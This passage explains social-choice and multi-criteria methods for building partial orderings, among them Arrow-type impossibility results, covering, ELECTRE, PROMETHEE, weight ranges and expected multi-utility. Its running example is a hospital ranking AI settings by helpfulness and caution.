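1. Sort the options by one criterion, from best to worst. Only an option earlier in the list can dominate the i-th option.
2. The i-th option is therefore maximal exactly when it is maximal among the first i options on the remaining criteria.
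3. If i options have Mᵢ maximal options on average on those remaining criteria, the chance that the i-th is one of them is Mᵢ/i.
4. Adding up these chances for every position in the list gives the average number of maximal options.

With two criteria, only one remains after the sorting, and a single criterion without ties always has one maximal option. The average number of maximal options among 100 is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Putting the two-criterion averages into the formula gives 14.3 for three criteria, and repeating this step gives the rest of the table.

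| Veto holders | Chance that a pair is ranked | Ranked pairs among 100 options (of 4,950) | Maximal options among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,950 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2,475 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | about 1,238 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1/16 | about 309 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 1/512 | about 10 | 93.8 |

Two or three veto holders can still reduce a long list to a shortlist, but ten can eliminate very little. When a hospital consults ten departments, the number with a veto matters more than the total. If only three have one, the third row applies.

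The number of completions also grows with the number of criteria, k. *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* reports an estimate by Graham Brightwell that, for n options, the n-th root of the number of completions grows in proportion to n raised to the power 1 − 1/k. The power is 0 with one criterion and 0.9 with ten, which is close to the value of 1 for options that nobody has ranked.

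The hospital's two criteria rank only one pair of its five options and leave four options maximal, because the most helpful settings tend to be the least cautious. Two random rankings of five options would, on average, agree on five pairs and leave 2.3 options maximal. Vetoes therefore leave the most pairs unranked when the criteria conflict, which is also when the hospital most needs help choosing.

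### Asking for slightly more than silence

The Pareto rule may rank very few pairs of options, so one might require the partial ordering to be at least somewhat informative. Arrow's impossibility returns under even modest versions of this requirement.

Pini and colleagues considered rankings that may have gaps, provided that either all the maximal options tie with each other or all the minimal options do. A hospital that always wanted to name a best setting, or several equally good ones, would need the maximal options to tie. They proved that, with at least two people and three options, any rule that satisfies independence and the weak Pareto principle and always produces such a ranking gives somebody a veto. This holds even if people's own rankings have gaps. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) restates the result in terms of graphs, and its proof uses the requirement of a single top or bottom level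 where Arrow's theorem uses completeness.

The consequence is harsher when people's own rankings are complete, because Weymark's theorem then guarantees at least one veto holder. If there were two, they could rank all the options in exactly opposite orders. Every pair would then be unranked, and there would be no single top or bottom level. So there can be only one veto holder, who is a dictator.

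Cato (2018), in *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, used an even weaker condition, *minimal comparability*, which requires only that, for every combination of individual rankings, the overall ranking orders or ties at least one pair of different options. This too leads to a dictator. Holliday and Kelley (2020), in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice*, give a short proof that uses the same two people with opposite rankings.

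The hospital is close to this situation. Its settings are A, B, D, E, C from most to least helpful, and C, E, B, D, A from most to least cautious. B ranks above D in both orders, and every other pair is reversed. If D were more cautious than B, the Pareto rule would rank nothing.

A related condition requires evidence that an unranked pair is not simply a tie. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok call a ranking *regular* if, for every unranked pair, some third option is better or worse than one of the two and unranked against the other. A slightly improved version of an option can serve as this third option, as in the small-improvement argument. The hospital's ranking is not regular, because A and C are unranked against everything. Adding A-plus to the list would provide the evidence for that pair, since A-plus is better than A and unranked against C. But Cato and, independently, Holliday and Kelley proved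 that no rule without a dictator can guarantee regularity for every combination of rankings. For example, two veto holders with opposite rankings leave every pair unranked, so no third option can provide the evidence.

These results are less troubling than Arrow's. They rule out a guarantee that covers every possible combination of rankings, and that guarantee fails when people are totally opposed. Where people agree on at least a few comparisons, the Pareto rule will rank something. An empty ranking accurately describes the situation of two people who both have a veto and disagree about every pair, but it is a serious problem for an institution that must produce some ordering however divided its members are.

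Dropping the Pareto principle does little to avoid Arrow's result. In 1968, Yasusuke Murakami replaced the principle with a weaker assumption, that any option can come out above any other for some combination of individual rankings. He showed that rules for complete rankings must still have either a dictator or an *inverse dictator*, whose strict preferences the overall ranking always reverses. Holliday and Kelley extended this work to rankings with gaps and found that, with independence and transitivity, a rule must treat unanimous strict preferences in one of three ways: always follow them, always reverse them, or always leave the pair unranked.

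The third kind of rule is possible, though it sounds absurd. With two people, Ann and Bob, a rule could rank a pair only when Ann is indifferent between them, and then follow Bob's strict preference. If both strictly prefer x to y, this rule leaves x and y unranked. Minimal comparability excludes such rules, again leaving only rules with a dictator or an inverse dictator.

Gaps help only if the overall ranking may contain them. Puppe and Tasnádi studied the reverse case, in which people's own rankings may have gaps but the overall ranking must be complete. Here even a dictatorship can violate independence. Suppose the dictator expresses no preferences and the rule ranks a above b and b above c. The dictator then says that c is better than a, and no other preferences change, so independence keeps a above b and b above c. By transitivity, a is still above c, which contradicts the dictator.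 Puppe and Tasnádi conclude that no rule of this kind can satisfy the weak Pareto principle, independence and a mild requirement that new support for a comparison never overturns it.

### Weakening independence as well

A rule that avoids vetoes and still produces a partial ordering has to weaken the independence condition. There are good reasons to think this condition is too strict. Marc Fleurbaey illustrates one with Ann and Bob, who each get a basket of fruit. Whether a division is free of envy depends on how each would feel about swapping baskets. The swap is a third option, so a rule that satisfies independence cannot take it into account when comparing two divisions.

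*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) separates two assumptions that Arrow combined. One is that the choice from a list of options must not depend on preferences about options outside the list. The other is that a single overall ranking governs the choice from every list. Weakening either assumption may avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

Holliday and Kelley keep a single ranking and weaken independence. They compare two elections with three voters. In the first, two voters rank the candidates abc and one ranks them bac. Ranking a above b seems reasonable. In the second, the voters' rankings are abc, bca and cab. Again two voters prefer a to b and one prefers b to a, but the three candidates are in symmetrical positions. A rule that treats voters and candidates equally and avoids cycles has to leave the candidates all tied or all unranked. Independence would then forbid ranking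 a above b in the first election too.

In their *advantage-standard model*, two things determine whether x ranks above y:

- The *advantage* of x over y depends only on how people rank those two. A natural measure is the number of people who prefer x minus the number who prefer y.
- The *standard* that the advantage must exceed depends on everything else in people's rankings. It can never be negative.

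Holliday and Kelley compare this with grading on a curve, where the mark needed to pass depends on how the rest of the class did. Other options can raise the advantage x needs to be ranked above y, but they cannot turn x's advantage into an advantage for y. If a rule of this kind ranks x above y in one election, then in another election where every voter ranks x and y the same way as before, it may leave them unranked but will never rank y above x.

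This weaker form of independence is not enough unless we also give up completeness. Nick Baigent proved in 1987 that a rule still gives somebody a veto if it satisfies this weaker independence condition and the weak Pareto principle, and always produces a complete and transitive ranking. Later authors pointed out that the proof needs at least four options.

With both conditions relaxed, Holliday and Kelley find a rule that produces partial orderings and gives nobody a veto. It uses *covering*, which Donald Gillies introduced in 1959. Option x covers option y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x by majority also beats y. The rule ranks x above y when x covers y, ties them when they win and lose against exactly the same options, and otherwise leaves them unranked.

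Covering is transitive even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose x covers y and y covers z. Since x beats y, and everything that beats y also beats z, x beats z. Anything that beats x also beats y, and therefore z. So x covers z.

The following example has three voters and four options:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | d, a, b, c |
| 3 | c, d, b, a |

The three voters do not all agree on any pair, so the Pareto rule ranks nothing. By majority, a beats b and c, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats both a and b. These results contain cycles, such as a over c, c over d and d over a. But a covers b, because a beats b and d, the only option that beats a, also beats b. In no other pair does one option cover the other. For instance, b beats c but does not cover it, because d beats b but loses to c. The covering rule therefore ranks one pair out of six and leaves a,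 c and d as maximal options.

Now suppose voter 3 swaps d and b, so that their ranking is c, b, d, a. Voter 3 still prefers b to a, so nobody's ranking of those two has changed. But b now beats d, and d still beats a, so a no longer covers b. The pair becomes unranked, which violates independence. The swap also makes b cover c, although nobody's ranking of those two has changed either. If voter 3 made the swap to protect b from a, it had the unwanted effect of removing c, the voter's favourite, from the maximal options.

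Holliday and Kelley report that the covering rule also behaves oddly when a voter is added, since a new voter who ranks a maximal option first can cause the rule to eliminate that option. Two other rules that fit their model, Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle, use the size of each majority and can rank pairs that covering leaves unranked. But the resulting rankings are not always transitive, so not always partial orderings.

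Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how many people or criteria there are. Holliday and Kelley accept that the Pareto rule may suit a small committee that values unanimity, but consider it impractical to give every voter in a large election a veto. For a hospital with two criteria, the covering rule adds no strict preferences to those of the Pareto rule, because an option wins a majority only if both criteria favour it, or one favours it and the other is indifferent, which is the definition of dominance. B ranks above D, and no other setting ranks above another. The covering rule does tie A, C and E with one another, because none of them wins or loses against any other setting, but it leaves the remaining six pairs unranked.

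The result changes if the hospital adds speed as a third criterion. Suppose the settings, from fastest to slowest, are A, D, B, E, C. The helpfulness and speed rankings agree on every pair except B and D, where the caution ranking matches the helpfulness ranking. The majorities now contain no cycles, and the covering rule produces the complete ranking A, B, D, E, C, with the least cautious setting first and the most cautious last. The safety officer disagrees with nine of the ten comparisons and could have blocked all nine under the Pareto rule.

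## Letting most criteria decide

With speed as a third criterion, the covering rule puts the hospital's least cautious setting first, while the Pareto rule leaves all the settings unranked. The hospital might prefer a rule between these two, which goes with most criteria when two settings differ little in caution and leaves them unranked when they differ a lot.

Bernard Roy developed the ELECTRE family of methods on this principle in the 1960s. *ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) reports that analysts have since applied them to problems ranging from water management to recruitment.

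### Concordance and veto

Bouyssou, in *Outranking relations*, gives the exact definition of the original version, ELECTRE I. With weights that add up to 1, it compares x with y as follows:

1. Add up the weights of the criteria on which x is at least as good as y. The total is the *concordance index* of x over y.
2. Check that the index reaches a *concordance threshold*, which the analyst sets somewhere between 0.5 and 1.
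3. Check each criterion for a *discordance veto*. If x is worse than y by more than that criterion's veto threshold, the comparison fails, however high the index.
4. If x passes both tests, it *outranks* y, meaning that x counts as at least as good as y.

Preferences, ties and unranked pairs then follow as in any partial ordering. The weights work like votes rather than exchange rates, because a criterion contributes the same weight whether x wins on it narrowly or by a wide margin.

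Suppose the hospital gives helpfulness, caution and speed equal weights, requires two of the three to support a ranking, and allows a veto only on caution. The result depends on how large a loss of caution the hospital will accept.

| Largest loss of caution accepted | Pairs ranked (of 10) | Maximal settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | A, B, C |
| 2 points | 6 | A, B |
| 3 points | 8 | A |
| No limit | 10 | A |

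The safety officer can block a ranking only where the loss of caution is large, whereas under the Pareto rule any loss is enough. The hospital still doesn't have to decide how much improvement on the other criteria would make up for a given loss of caution.

However, the result may not be transitive. With a limit of 2 points, A ranks above D and D ranks above E, but A is 3.5 points less cautious than E, so A is unranked against E. In a partial ordering of a finite list, an option that is the only maximal one is also best. Here, with a limit of 3 points, A is the only maximal setting but is not best, because it is unranked against C and E.

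Later versions of ELECTRE also ignore differences too small to matter. Figueira and colleagues compare two options on four equally weighted criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. A weighted sum puts the first ahead by 8.125 to 8.1, but raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 reverses the order.

Now suppose that a shortfall of up to 1 point does not count, one of more than 2 points counts fully, and anything in between counts in part. The first option's index is 0.75 because it is far behind on the fourth criterion. The second option is 1.2 points behind on each of the first two criteria, which still contribute 80% of their weight, so its index is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.9. (The paper misprints the total as 0.8.) With a concordance threshold of 0.8, the second option is preferred. With a threshold of 0.7, the two would tie unless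 a 3-point veto stopped the first option from outranking the second. Changing 7.3 to 7.5 does not affect these results.

### How high the threshold has to be

Even without vetoes, majorities can form a cycle. Suppose five equally weighted criteria rank three options. Two rank them x, y, z; two rank them y, z, x; and one ranks them z, x, y.

| Comparison | Criteria in favour | Concordance index |
|---|---|---|
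| x over y | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| y over z | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| z over x | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |

At a threshold of 0.6, all three comparisons pass, so every option has another ranked above it and none is maximal. At 0.8, only "y over z" passes, so x and y are maximal.

With m options, a threshold above (m − 1)/m always prevents cycles, provided that a criterion supports x over y only if it strictly favours x. The proof is short:

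1. Suppose that k of the options form a cycle, with the first above the second, the second above the third, and so on until the last is above the first.
2. Each of these k comparisons has support of more than (m − 1)/m. The criteria that do not support it therefore have a total weight of less than 1/m.
3. Together, the criteria that fail to support at least one of the comparisons weigh less than k/m, which is at most 1.
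4. Some criterion must therefore support all k comparisons. But it would then have to rank the first option above itself, which is impossible.

For three options, the threshold must exceed two thirds to rule out cycles, so 0.8 is high enough but 0.6 is not. No lower threshold can guarantee this. If m equally weighted criteria rank m options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option, the result is a cycle in which all but one of the criteria support each step.

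The guarantee requires a threshold above 0.8 for five options and above 0.95 for twenty. If the criteria have equal weights and there are at least as many options as criteria, only unanimity is enough. A hospital comparing ten settings on ten criteria would again need all ten criteria to agree.

Ties weaken the guarantee further, because ELECTRE counts a tie as support for both options. Bouyssou proved that, at any threshold strictly between 0.5 and 1, one can choose criteria that produce any pattern of comparisons, including cycles. Suppose a criterion with a weight of 0.7 ties three options, and three criteria with weights of 0.1 each rank them in the orders x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Then x over y, y over z and z over x each have an index of 0.9, while the reverse comparisons have 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 therefore gives a cycle.

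Preventing cycles does not guarantee transitivity either. Suppose one of the two criteria, among the same five, that ranked the options y, z, x now ranks them x, y, z. Four criteria then favour x over y and four favour y over z, but only three favour x over z. At a threshold of 0.8, x and z are unranked relative to each other. The hospital could add the missing comparison without creating a cycle, but it would then rank x above z with less support than the threshold requires.

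These difficulties resemble those in Arrow's theorem, and Bouyssou proved a version for criteria in *On some properties of outranking relations based on a concordance-discordance principle*. It applies to rules that respect unanimity and depend only on which criteria favour which option. If such a rule's strict preferences are transitive, some group of criteria forms an oligarchy. If the rule only avoids cycles, and extra support never hurts an option, at least one criterion has a veto.

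The theorem requires the options to include every combination of several levels on each criterion. But it needs only one table of scores, so it avoids Susan Hurley's objection to applying Arrow's theorem to moral criteria. A hospital whose five settings produce no cycle may find one when it adds more. Vetoes for large differences can remove cycles but can also destroy transitivity, so they are not a dependable remedy.

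### When nobody objects

Each step in the five-criteria cycle has at least one criterion against it. Cycles can still arise under a rule that ranks x above y only when nearly everyone prefers x and nobody prefers y. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto, 2024) shows that this can happen when people's own preferences have gaps.

Sakamoto's condition applies to a group of n people. If n − 1 of them strictly prefer x to y, and the remaining person does not prefer y to x, then x must rank above y. The remaining person may be indifferent or unable to compare the two.

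Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara could each become a scholar, an artisan or an artist. Each career has a high, a middle and a low grade, which differ somewhat in income and awards. All three prefer a higher grade within the same career, but none of them can compare different careers, whatever the grades.

| Allocation | Ann | Bob | Cara | Cannot compare it with the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scholar, middle | Artisan, high | Artist, low | Cara |
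| 2 | Scholar, low | Artisan, middle | Scholar, high | Ann |
| 3 | Artist, high | Artisan, low | Scholar, middle | Bob |
| 4 | Artist, middle | Artist, high | Scholar, low | Cara |
| 5 | Artist, low | Artist, middle | Artist, high | Ann |
| 6 | Scholar, high | Artist, low | Artist, middle | Bob (with allocation 1) |

From each row to the next, two people drop a grade, and the third moves from the low grade of one career to the high grade of another. The two who drop prefer the earlier allocation, and the third cannot say which is better. The condition therefore ranks allocation 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and so on to 6. But it also ranks 6 above 1, because Ann and Cara prefer 6 and Bob cannot compare the two. The same pattern works for larger groups, so a cycle can occur even when 99 of 100 people support each ranking and the other person cannot compare the two allocations.

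The condition would be harmless if everyone could rank every pair. The remaining person would then find x at least as good as y at each step, and nobody's ranking can contain such a cycle. The cycle appears only because the condition treats being unable to compare two options like being indifferent between them. Counting real gaps in people's rankings as abstentions when adding up reported preferences carries the same risk.

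The example requires Cara to have no preference between different kinds of job even when one pays the lowest grade and the other the highest. This is plausible if the grades differ by a few thousand dollars, as with the philosophy and banking jobs, but if the lowest grade meant poverty, she would probably have a preference.

Sakamoto is mainly concerned with comparisons between populations of different sizes, where one person exists in only one of the two situations. Under a rule that treats people alike, avoids cycles and never compares one person's welfare with another's, that one missing comparison blocks what everyone else prefers. Sakamoto considers assigning a value to non-existence, which makes the comparison possible but leads to other conclusions that are hard to accept. Leaving such pairs unranked also avoids the cycle, but Sakamoto objects that the resulting ordering would rank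 almost nothing.

### Two scores in place of a vote

PROMETHEE avoids cycles by giving each option scores that depend on how it compares with all the others. Brans, Vincke and Mareschal (1986), in *How to select and how to rank projects*, describe the method in these steps:

1. For each criterion, turn the amount by which x beats y into a degree of preference between 0 and 1. The degree might jump to 1 as soon as x is better, or rise gradually with the difference.
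2. Take the weighted average of these degrees over all criteria.
3. Add up the averages for x against every other option. This is the *leaving flow* of x, which measures how strongly it beats the others.
4. Add up the averages for every other option against x. This is its *entering flow*, which measures how strongly the others beat it.

PROMETHEE I ranks x above y if x does at least as well on both flows and better on one. If x does better on one flow and y does better on the other, it leaves the pair unranked. This is dominance again, with the two flows as the criteria, so the result is always a partial ordering. PROMETHEE II subtracts the entering flow from the leaving flow and ranks every pair by the difference, called the *net flow*.

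Brans and colleagues apply both versions to six hydroelectric projects, using six equally weighted criteria such as construction cost and the number of villages to evacuate.

| Project | Leaving flow (higher is better) | Entering flow (lower is better) | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.274 | 0.808 | 1.466 |
| 2 | 1.980 | 1.895 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 1.644 | 1.746 | −0.102 |
| 6 | 1.500 | 1.774 | −0.274 |
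| 3 | 1.234 | 1.681 | −0.447 |
| 1 | 1.099 | 1.827 | −0.728 |

Project 5 is best on both flows. Project 2 has the second-best leaving flow but the worst entering flow, so PROMETHEE I ranks it only against project 5. Overall, PROMETHEE I ranks nine of the fifteen pairs. PROMETHEE II puts project 2 second, which hides how badly it does in some comparisons. Brans and colleagues accept that a complete ranking makes deciding easier, but consider the partial one more realistic.

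PROMETHEE I can also rank options when the criteria conflict sharply. In the original five-criteria example, if any difference counts as a full preference, the leaving flows are 1.2 for y, 1.0 for x and 0.8 for z, and the entering flows are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Both give the order y, x, z, although x beats y on three of the five criteria. When every difference counts fully and there are no ties, an option's two flows add up to the number of other options, so both flows always give the same order. Pairs can be left unranked only when some differences count in part or not at all. PROMETHEE also has no veto, as *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) points out, so it can rank an option highly despite a very bad score on one criterion.

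Avoiding both vetoes and cycles means giving up Arrow's independence condition. Without z, x would have a leaving flow of 0.6 and an entering flow of 0.4, and would rank above y. Adding z puts y above x, even though the ranking of x and y on each criterion stays the same. Someone who wanted y to win would therefore have a reason to propose z.

### Rank reversals and arbitrary thresholds

Critics call such changes *rank reversals*, and some versions of ELECTRE produce them too. ELECTRE II and III turn the pairwise comparisons into two rankings, one built from the top down and one from the bottom up, and keep only the comparisons on which the two agree. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008), in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, tested whether making a losing option worse could change the winner.

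Wang and Triantaphyllou examined a choice among five sites for a wastewater plant in Ireland. ELECTRE II originally ranked site 2 first, but when they lowered site 3's score by one point on all seven criteria, sites 2 and 5 tied for first. They explain how this can happen with three options. Suppose the first two tie with each other, but the first outranks the third strongly and the second outranks it only weakly, so the first option ranks first overall. If the third gets worse, both outrank it strongly, and the first loses its advantage. In simulations with 10,000 random problems for each problem size, reversals usually became more common as the number of options grew.

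Figueira and Roy (2009) replied in *A note on the paper "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives"* that these results should be interpreted differently. In their survey, Figueira and colleagues develop this point, regarding reversals as natural in methods based on pairwise comparison and as a sign that the evidence about the two options is weak. A weighted sum may give a stable order, but only by treating rough scores as precise measurements. They add that many real decisions involve a short, fixed list of options.

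This is a reasonable defence if the analyst checks for reversals and reports them. But a hospital that runs the method once gets no warning that a different list of options would have changed the ranking. If the hospital only needs to know which settings are acceptable, it can avoid this problem by using ELECTRE Tri-B, which sorts options into categories by comparing each one with fixed boundaries rather than with the other options.

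The other common complaint is that the thresholds are arbitrary. In the hospital's case, raising the caution limit from 1 point to 3 reduces the number of maximal settings from three to one, and the scores don't determine which limit is right. Figueira and colleagues agree that weights and veto thresholds have no "true value" in the decision maker's mind. They see the analyst's job as building these parameters with the decision maker and showing what follows from them, rather than discovering a best option that already exists. That is a fair account of what the method can do, but it gives a patients' representative who dislikes the limit no reason to accept it.

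Brans and colleagues, who developed PROMETHEE, tested how much the exact thresholds matter by randomly changing them by up to 20% in 21 problems. On average, about 2.4% of the comparisons in PROMETHEE's partial rankings changed, compared with 6% to 8% for ELECTRE III. The number of options and criteria had little effect. Rankings were less stable when the criteria disagreed more, and especially when many differences between scores were close to a threshold.

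Analysts can also infer parameters from judgements the decision maker is already sure of. Figueira and colleagues report experiments with ELECTRE Tri-B in which about two sorted examples per criterion were enough to find suitable weights and a cut-off for outranking, with the other thresholds fixed. They also describe running the method with many different parameter values and recording how often each option lands in each category. If nearly all the runs placed setting D in the unacceptable category, the hospital could reject it without agreeing on exact weights.

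## Ranges of weights and sets of utility functions

The hospital can also add up weighted scores without choosing exact weights. It agrees on a range of reasonable weights for helpfulness and caution, and ranks one setting at least as high as another if the first setting's total is at least as high at every weight in the range. Unlike ELECTRE's results, this ranking is always transitive, for the same reason that the Pareto ranking is.

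In return, the hospital has to say roughly how much helpfulness it would give up for a point of caution. Neither the Pareto rule nor ELECTRE requires this.

### Between no comparison and exact comparison

The method goes back to Sen's 1970 work on partial comparability, in which the scores were levels of welfare and the weights converted one person's units into another's. If nothing is known about the conversion, every set of weights is admissible, including those that count only one person. One option then ranks at least as high as another only if it is at least as good for each person, which is the Pareto rule. If the exact conversion is known, only one set of weights remains, and adding up the weighted welfare gives a complete utilitarian ranking.

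*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) describes Sen's model as a utilitarian sum whose weights are known only to lie within a certain set. The resulting ordering ranks more pairs than the Pareto rule and fewer than a sum with exact weights.

In a Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) used Nero and the burning of Rome to illustrate a rough comparison. Few people would doubt that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost. Suppose he gained 10 units on his own scale and a million others each lost one unit on theirs. The fire would be an improvement only if one of Nero's units were worth more than 100,000 of the average Roman's. Anyone who rules that out can rank the two outcomes, even without knowing whether one of Nero's units is worth half of another Roman's unit or two of them.

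Sen argued that rough comparisons are often enough for social decisions. Pivato gives examples from public policy, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of welfare between people have no scientific content. Pivato answers that people make similar comparisons all the time. Someone deciding whether to get an education or undergo psychotherapy has to judge which of their possible future selves, with different tastes and beliefs, would be better off. But people can draw on memories of how they have changed, and they have no such memories of a stranger's life, so Pivato's argument supports wide ranges of weights better than narrow ones.

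### A range for the hospital

Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on caution. Setting A scores 9w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 6w. Suppose the hospital considers any w from 0.30 to 0.45 reasonable.

| Setting | Score | At w = 0.30 | At w = 0.42 | At w = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 6w | 4.80 | 5.52 | 5.70 |
| B | 6 + w | 6.30 | 6.42 | 6.45 |
| C | 8 − 4w | 6.80 | 6.32 | 6.20 |
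| D | 5 + w | 5.30 | 5.42 | 5.45 |
| E | 6.5 − 1.5w | 6.05 | 5.87 | 5.83 |

Each score is linear in w, so a setting that scores higher than another at both ends of the range also scores higher everywhere in between. The hospital therefore only has to compare the scores at 0.30 and 0.45. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order at both weights. B and C change places, and so do A and D. The resulting partial ordering puts B and C at the top, E below them, and A and D at the bottom.

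Both changes happen at w = 0.4, because both pairs involve the same trade. B is three points more helpful than C and two points less cautious, and A differs from D in the same way. The hospital can rank both pairs by deciding whether three points of helpfulness are worth more than two points of caution. At w = 0.42 they are, and the ranking is B, C, E, A, D.

Narrowing the range extends the ordering, as Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, points out for measures of how well people live:

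| Range of w | Pairs ranked (of 10) | Maximal settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | A, B, C, E |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 0.30 to 0.55 | 6 | B, C |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 8 | B, C |
| 0.41 to 0.45 | 10 | B |

If one setting scores strictly higher than another at every weight in a range, it also does so in any narrower range, so the hospital never has to withdraw that ranking when it narrows the range. A ranking may not survive narrowing if the two settings tie at some weight. With a range from 0.40 to 0.45, B ranks above C because it never scores lower than C and usually scores higher. But they tie at 0.40, so a hospital that settled on that weight would replace the strict ranking with a tie.

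When the weight ranges from 0.30 to 0.45, neither criterion has a veto. B ranks above E although E is more cautious, and C ranks above E although E is more helpful. This does not contradict Weymark's theorem about veto holders, which assumes that nobody can compare one scale with another.

Small changes to the ends of the range, such as from 0.30 to 0.29, don't affect the rankings in this example. Any lower end from 0.20 to just under 0.40 gives the same eight rankings, as does any upper end from just over 0.40 to 0.46. The choice of an end may be as arbitrary as the choice of an exact weight, but it needs careful thought only if two settings change places near that end.

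Some pairs can be ranked with very little comparison between the objectives. B ranks above E as long as a point of caution is worth less than four points of helpfulness, but B ranks above C only if it is worth less than one and a half. In *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, Blackorby (1975) similarly asked how little interpersonal comparison is enough to rank two given options. In Blackorby's model, a person who feels more strongly about a pair has a larger say in its ranking, and the procedure produces a nested series of partial orderings.

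Someone still has to choose the range of weights. For living standards, Sen distinguishes between how a person values their own life and the standards widely shared in their society, and considers each appropriate for some purposes. A hospital could ask its own patients how they would trade helpfulness against caution, or it could follow professional standards. If the answers vary, it can use a range wide enough to include them all and accept that more pairs of options will go unranked. Sen did not consider such gaps a failure.

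### What the scores have to mean

The meaning of the range from 0.30 to 0.45 depends on the two scales. Suppose the safety officer starts scoring caution out of 100, so that B's 6 becomes 60. Every weight in the range then gives the ranking C, E, B, D, A, which is the order from most to least cautious. To recover the original ranking, the hospital would have to change the range to about 0.81 to 0.89. So if a hospital asks its staff for "the weight of helpfulness" without showing them the scales, the question has no definite meaning.

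Changing the weights can undo a change of unit, and adding a constant to every caution score has no effect. Squaring the caution scores, however, causes a change that no range of weights can undo. C was two points more cautious than B, and D two points more cautious than A, but after squaring the differences are 28 and 16, so the two pairs no longer reverse order at the same weight. Under the Pareto rule, squaring the scores made no difference.

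Using a weight range therefore requires more than the order of the scores. The hospital must be able to say that the step from 3 to 5 in caution is as large as the step from 6 to 8. One way to give such statements a meaning is to compare options with gambles. The officer gave A, B and C caution scores of 3, 6 and 8. If these are utilities in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the officer should find B exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A, because 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.

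### Sets of utility functions

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a person with complete preferences assigns one utility to each outcome and prefers the gamble, or *lottery*, with the higher expected utility. They suggested in 1944 that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop the idea, and Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was unclear how to do so. Shapley and Baucells published one solution in 1998. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) gave another that needs only slightly modified versions of the standard axioms.

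The solution replaces the single utility function with a set of functions, U. Write E(u, p) for the expected value of u under lottery p. Then

p ≽ q if and only if E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U.

The literature calls this an *expected multi-utility representation*. For a finite list of outcomes, a preference relation over lotteries has such a representation exactly when it satisfies these axioms:

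- It is reflexive and transitive.
- *Independence*: if p is at least as good as q, this remains true when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. For example, someone who prefers cocoa to coffee also prefers a coin toss between cocoa and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- *Continuity*: if p is at least as good as q at every step as the two lotteries gradually change, this is still true of the lotteries they approach in the limit.

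These are the usual axioms without completeness, except that the continuity axiom is slightly stronger. If the preferences are also complete, a single utility function is enough.

Aumann illustrates this with a choice between cocoa and a gamble on tea or coffee. Suppose every utility function assigns 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, which the person likes less. One function assigns 0.4 to cocoa and another assigns 0.6. The person then prefers the gamble if the chance of tea is above 60%, prefers cocoa if it is below 40%, and cannot rank the two in between.

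Aumann's theory used a single function that agrees with all the person's preferences, such as one that values cocoa at 0.5. Dubra and colleagues object that such a function loses information. It ranks cocoa above a gamble with a 45% chance of tea, but doesn't show that the person has no view about this pair. Maximising it leads to only one maximal option, whereas the full set of functions identifies all of them. Dubra and colleagues also say they did not use Shapley and Baucells's result because it requires a technical assumption that is hard to justify as a condition on preferences.

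Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. The preferences stay the same if you multiply a function by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include a mixture of two functions already in the set. Dubra and colleagues proved that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when steps like these, together with taking limits, generate the same larger set from both. The number of functions in a set therefore does not measure how undecided somebody is. For example, the hospital's range from 0.30 to 0.45 contains infinitely many weights but represents the same ordering as its two end points.

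One can also start from preferences and derive the utility functions. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) shows that for a finite list of options, the admissible utility functions are those that satisfy a finite number of linear inequalities, one for each stated preference. Linear programming can then find what else follows from those preferences.

The hospital could find its weights in the same way. Suppose its staff are sure only that B is better than E and that E is better than A. The first judgement requires w to be above 0.2, and the second requires it to be below about 0.467. The remaining weights all give the same order for the same eight pairs as before, so the staff can rank eight pairs from two confident judgements without naming a weight.

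### Harsanyi's theorem

So far, adding up scores has been only one convenient method among several. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to use it. Suppose that each person has complete preferences over lotteries that satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that society's preferences do too. Suppose also that if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does society. Harsanyi's theorem states that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of people's utility functions, plus a constant, with no negative weights:

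u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ.

Here uᵢ is person i's utility function, θᵢ is that person's weight and γ is a constant that affects no comparison. The reasoning is as follows:

1. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. The value of a lottery to society therefore depends only on people's expected utilities.
2. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of their expected utilities. Because society also follows expected utility, the value of the coin toss to society is the average of the two social values.
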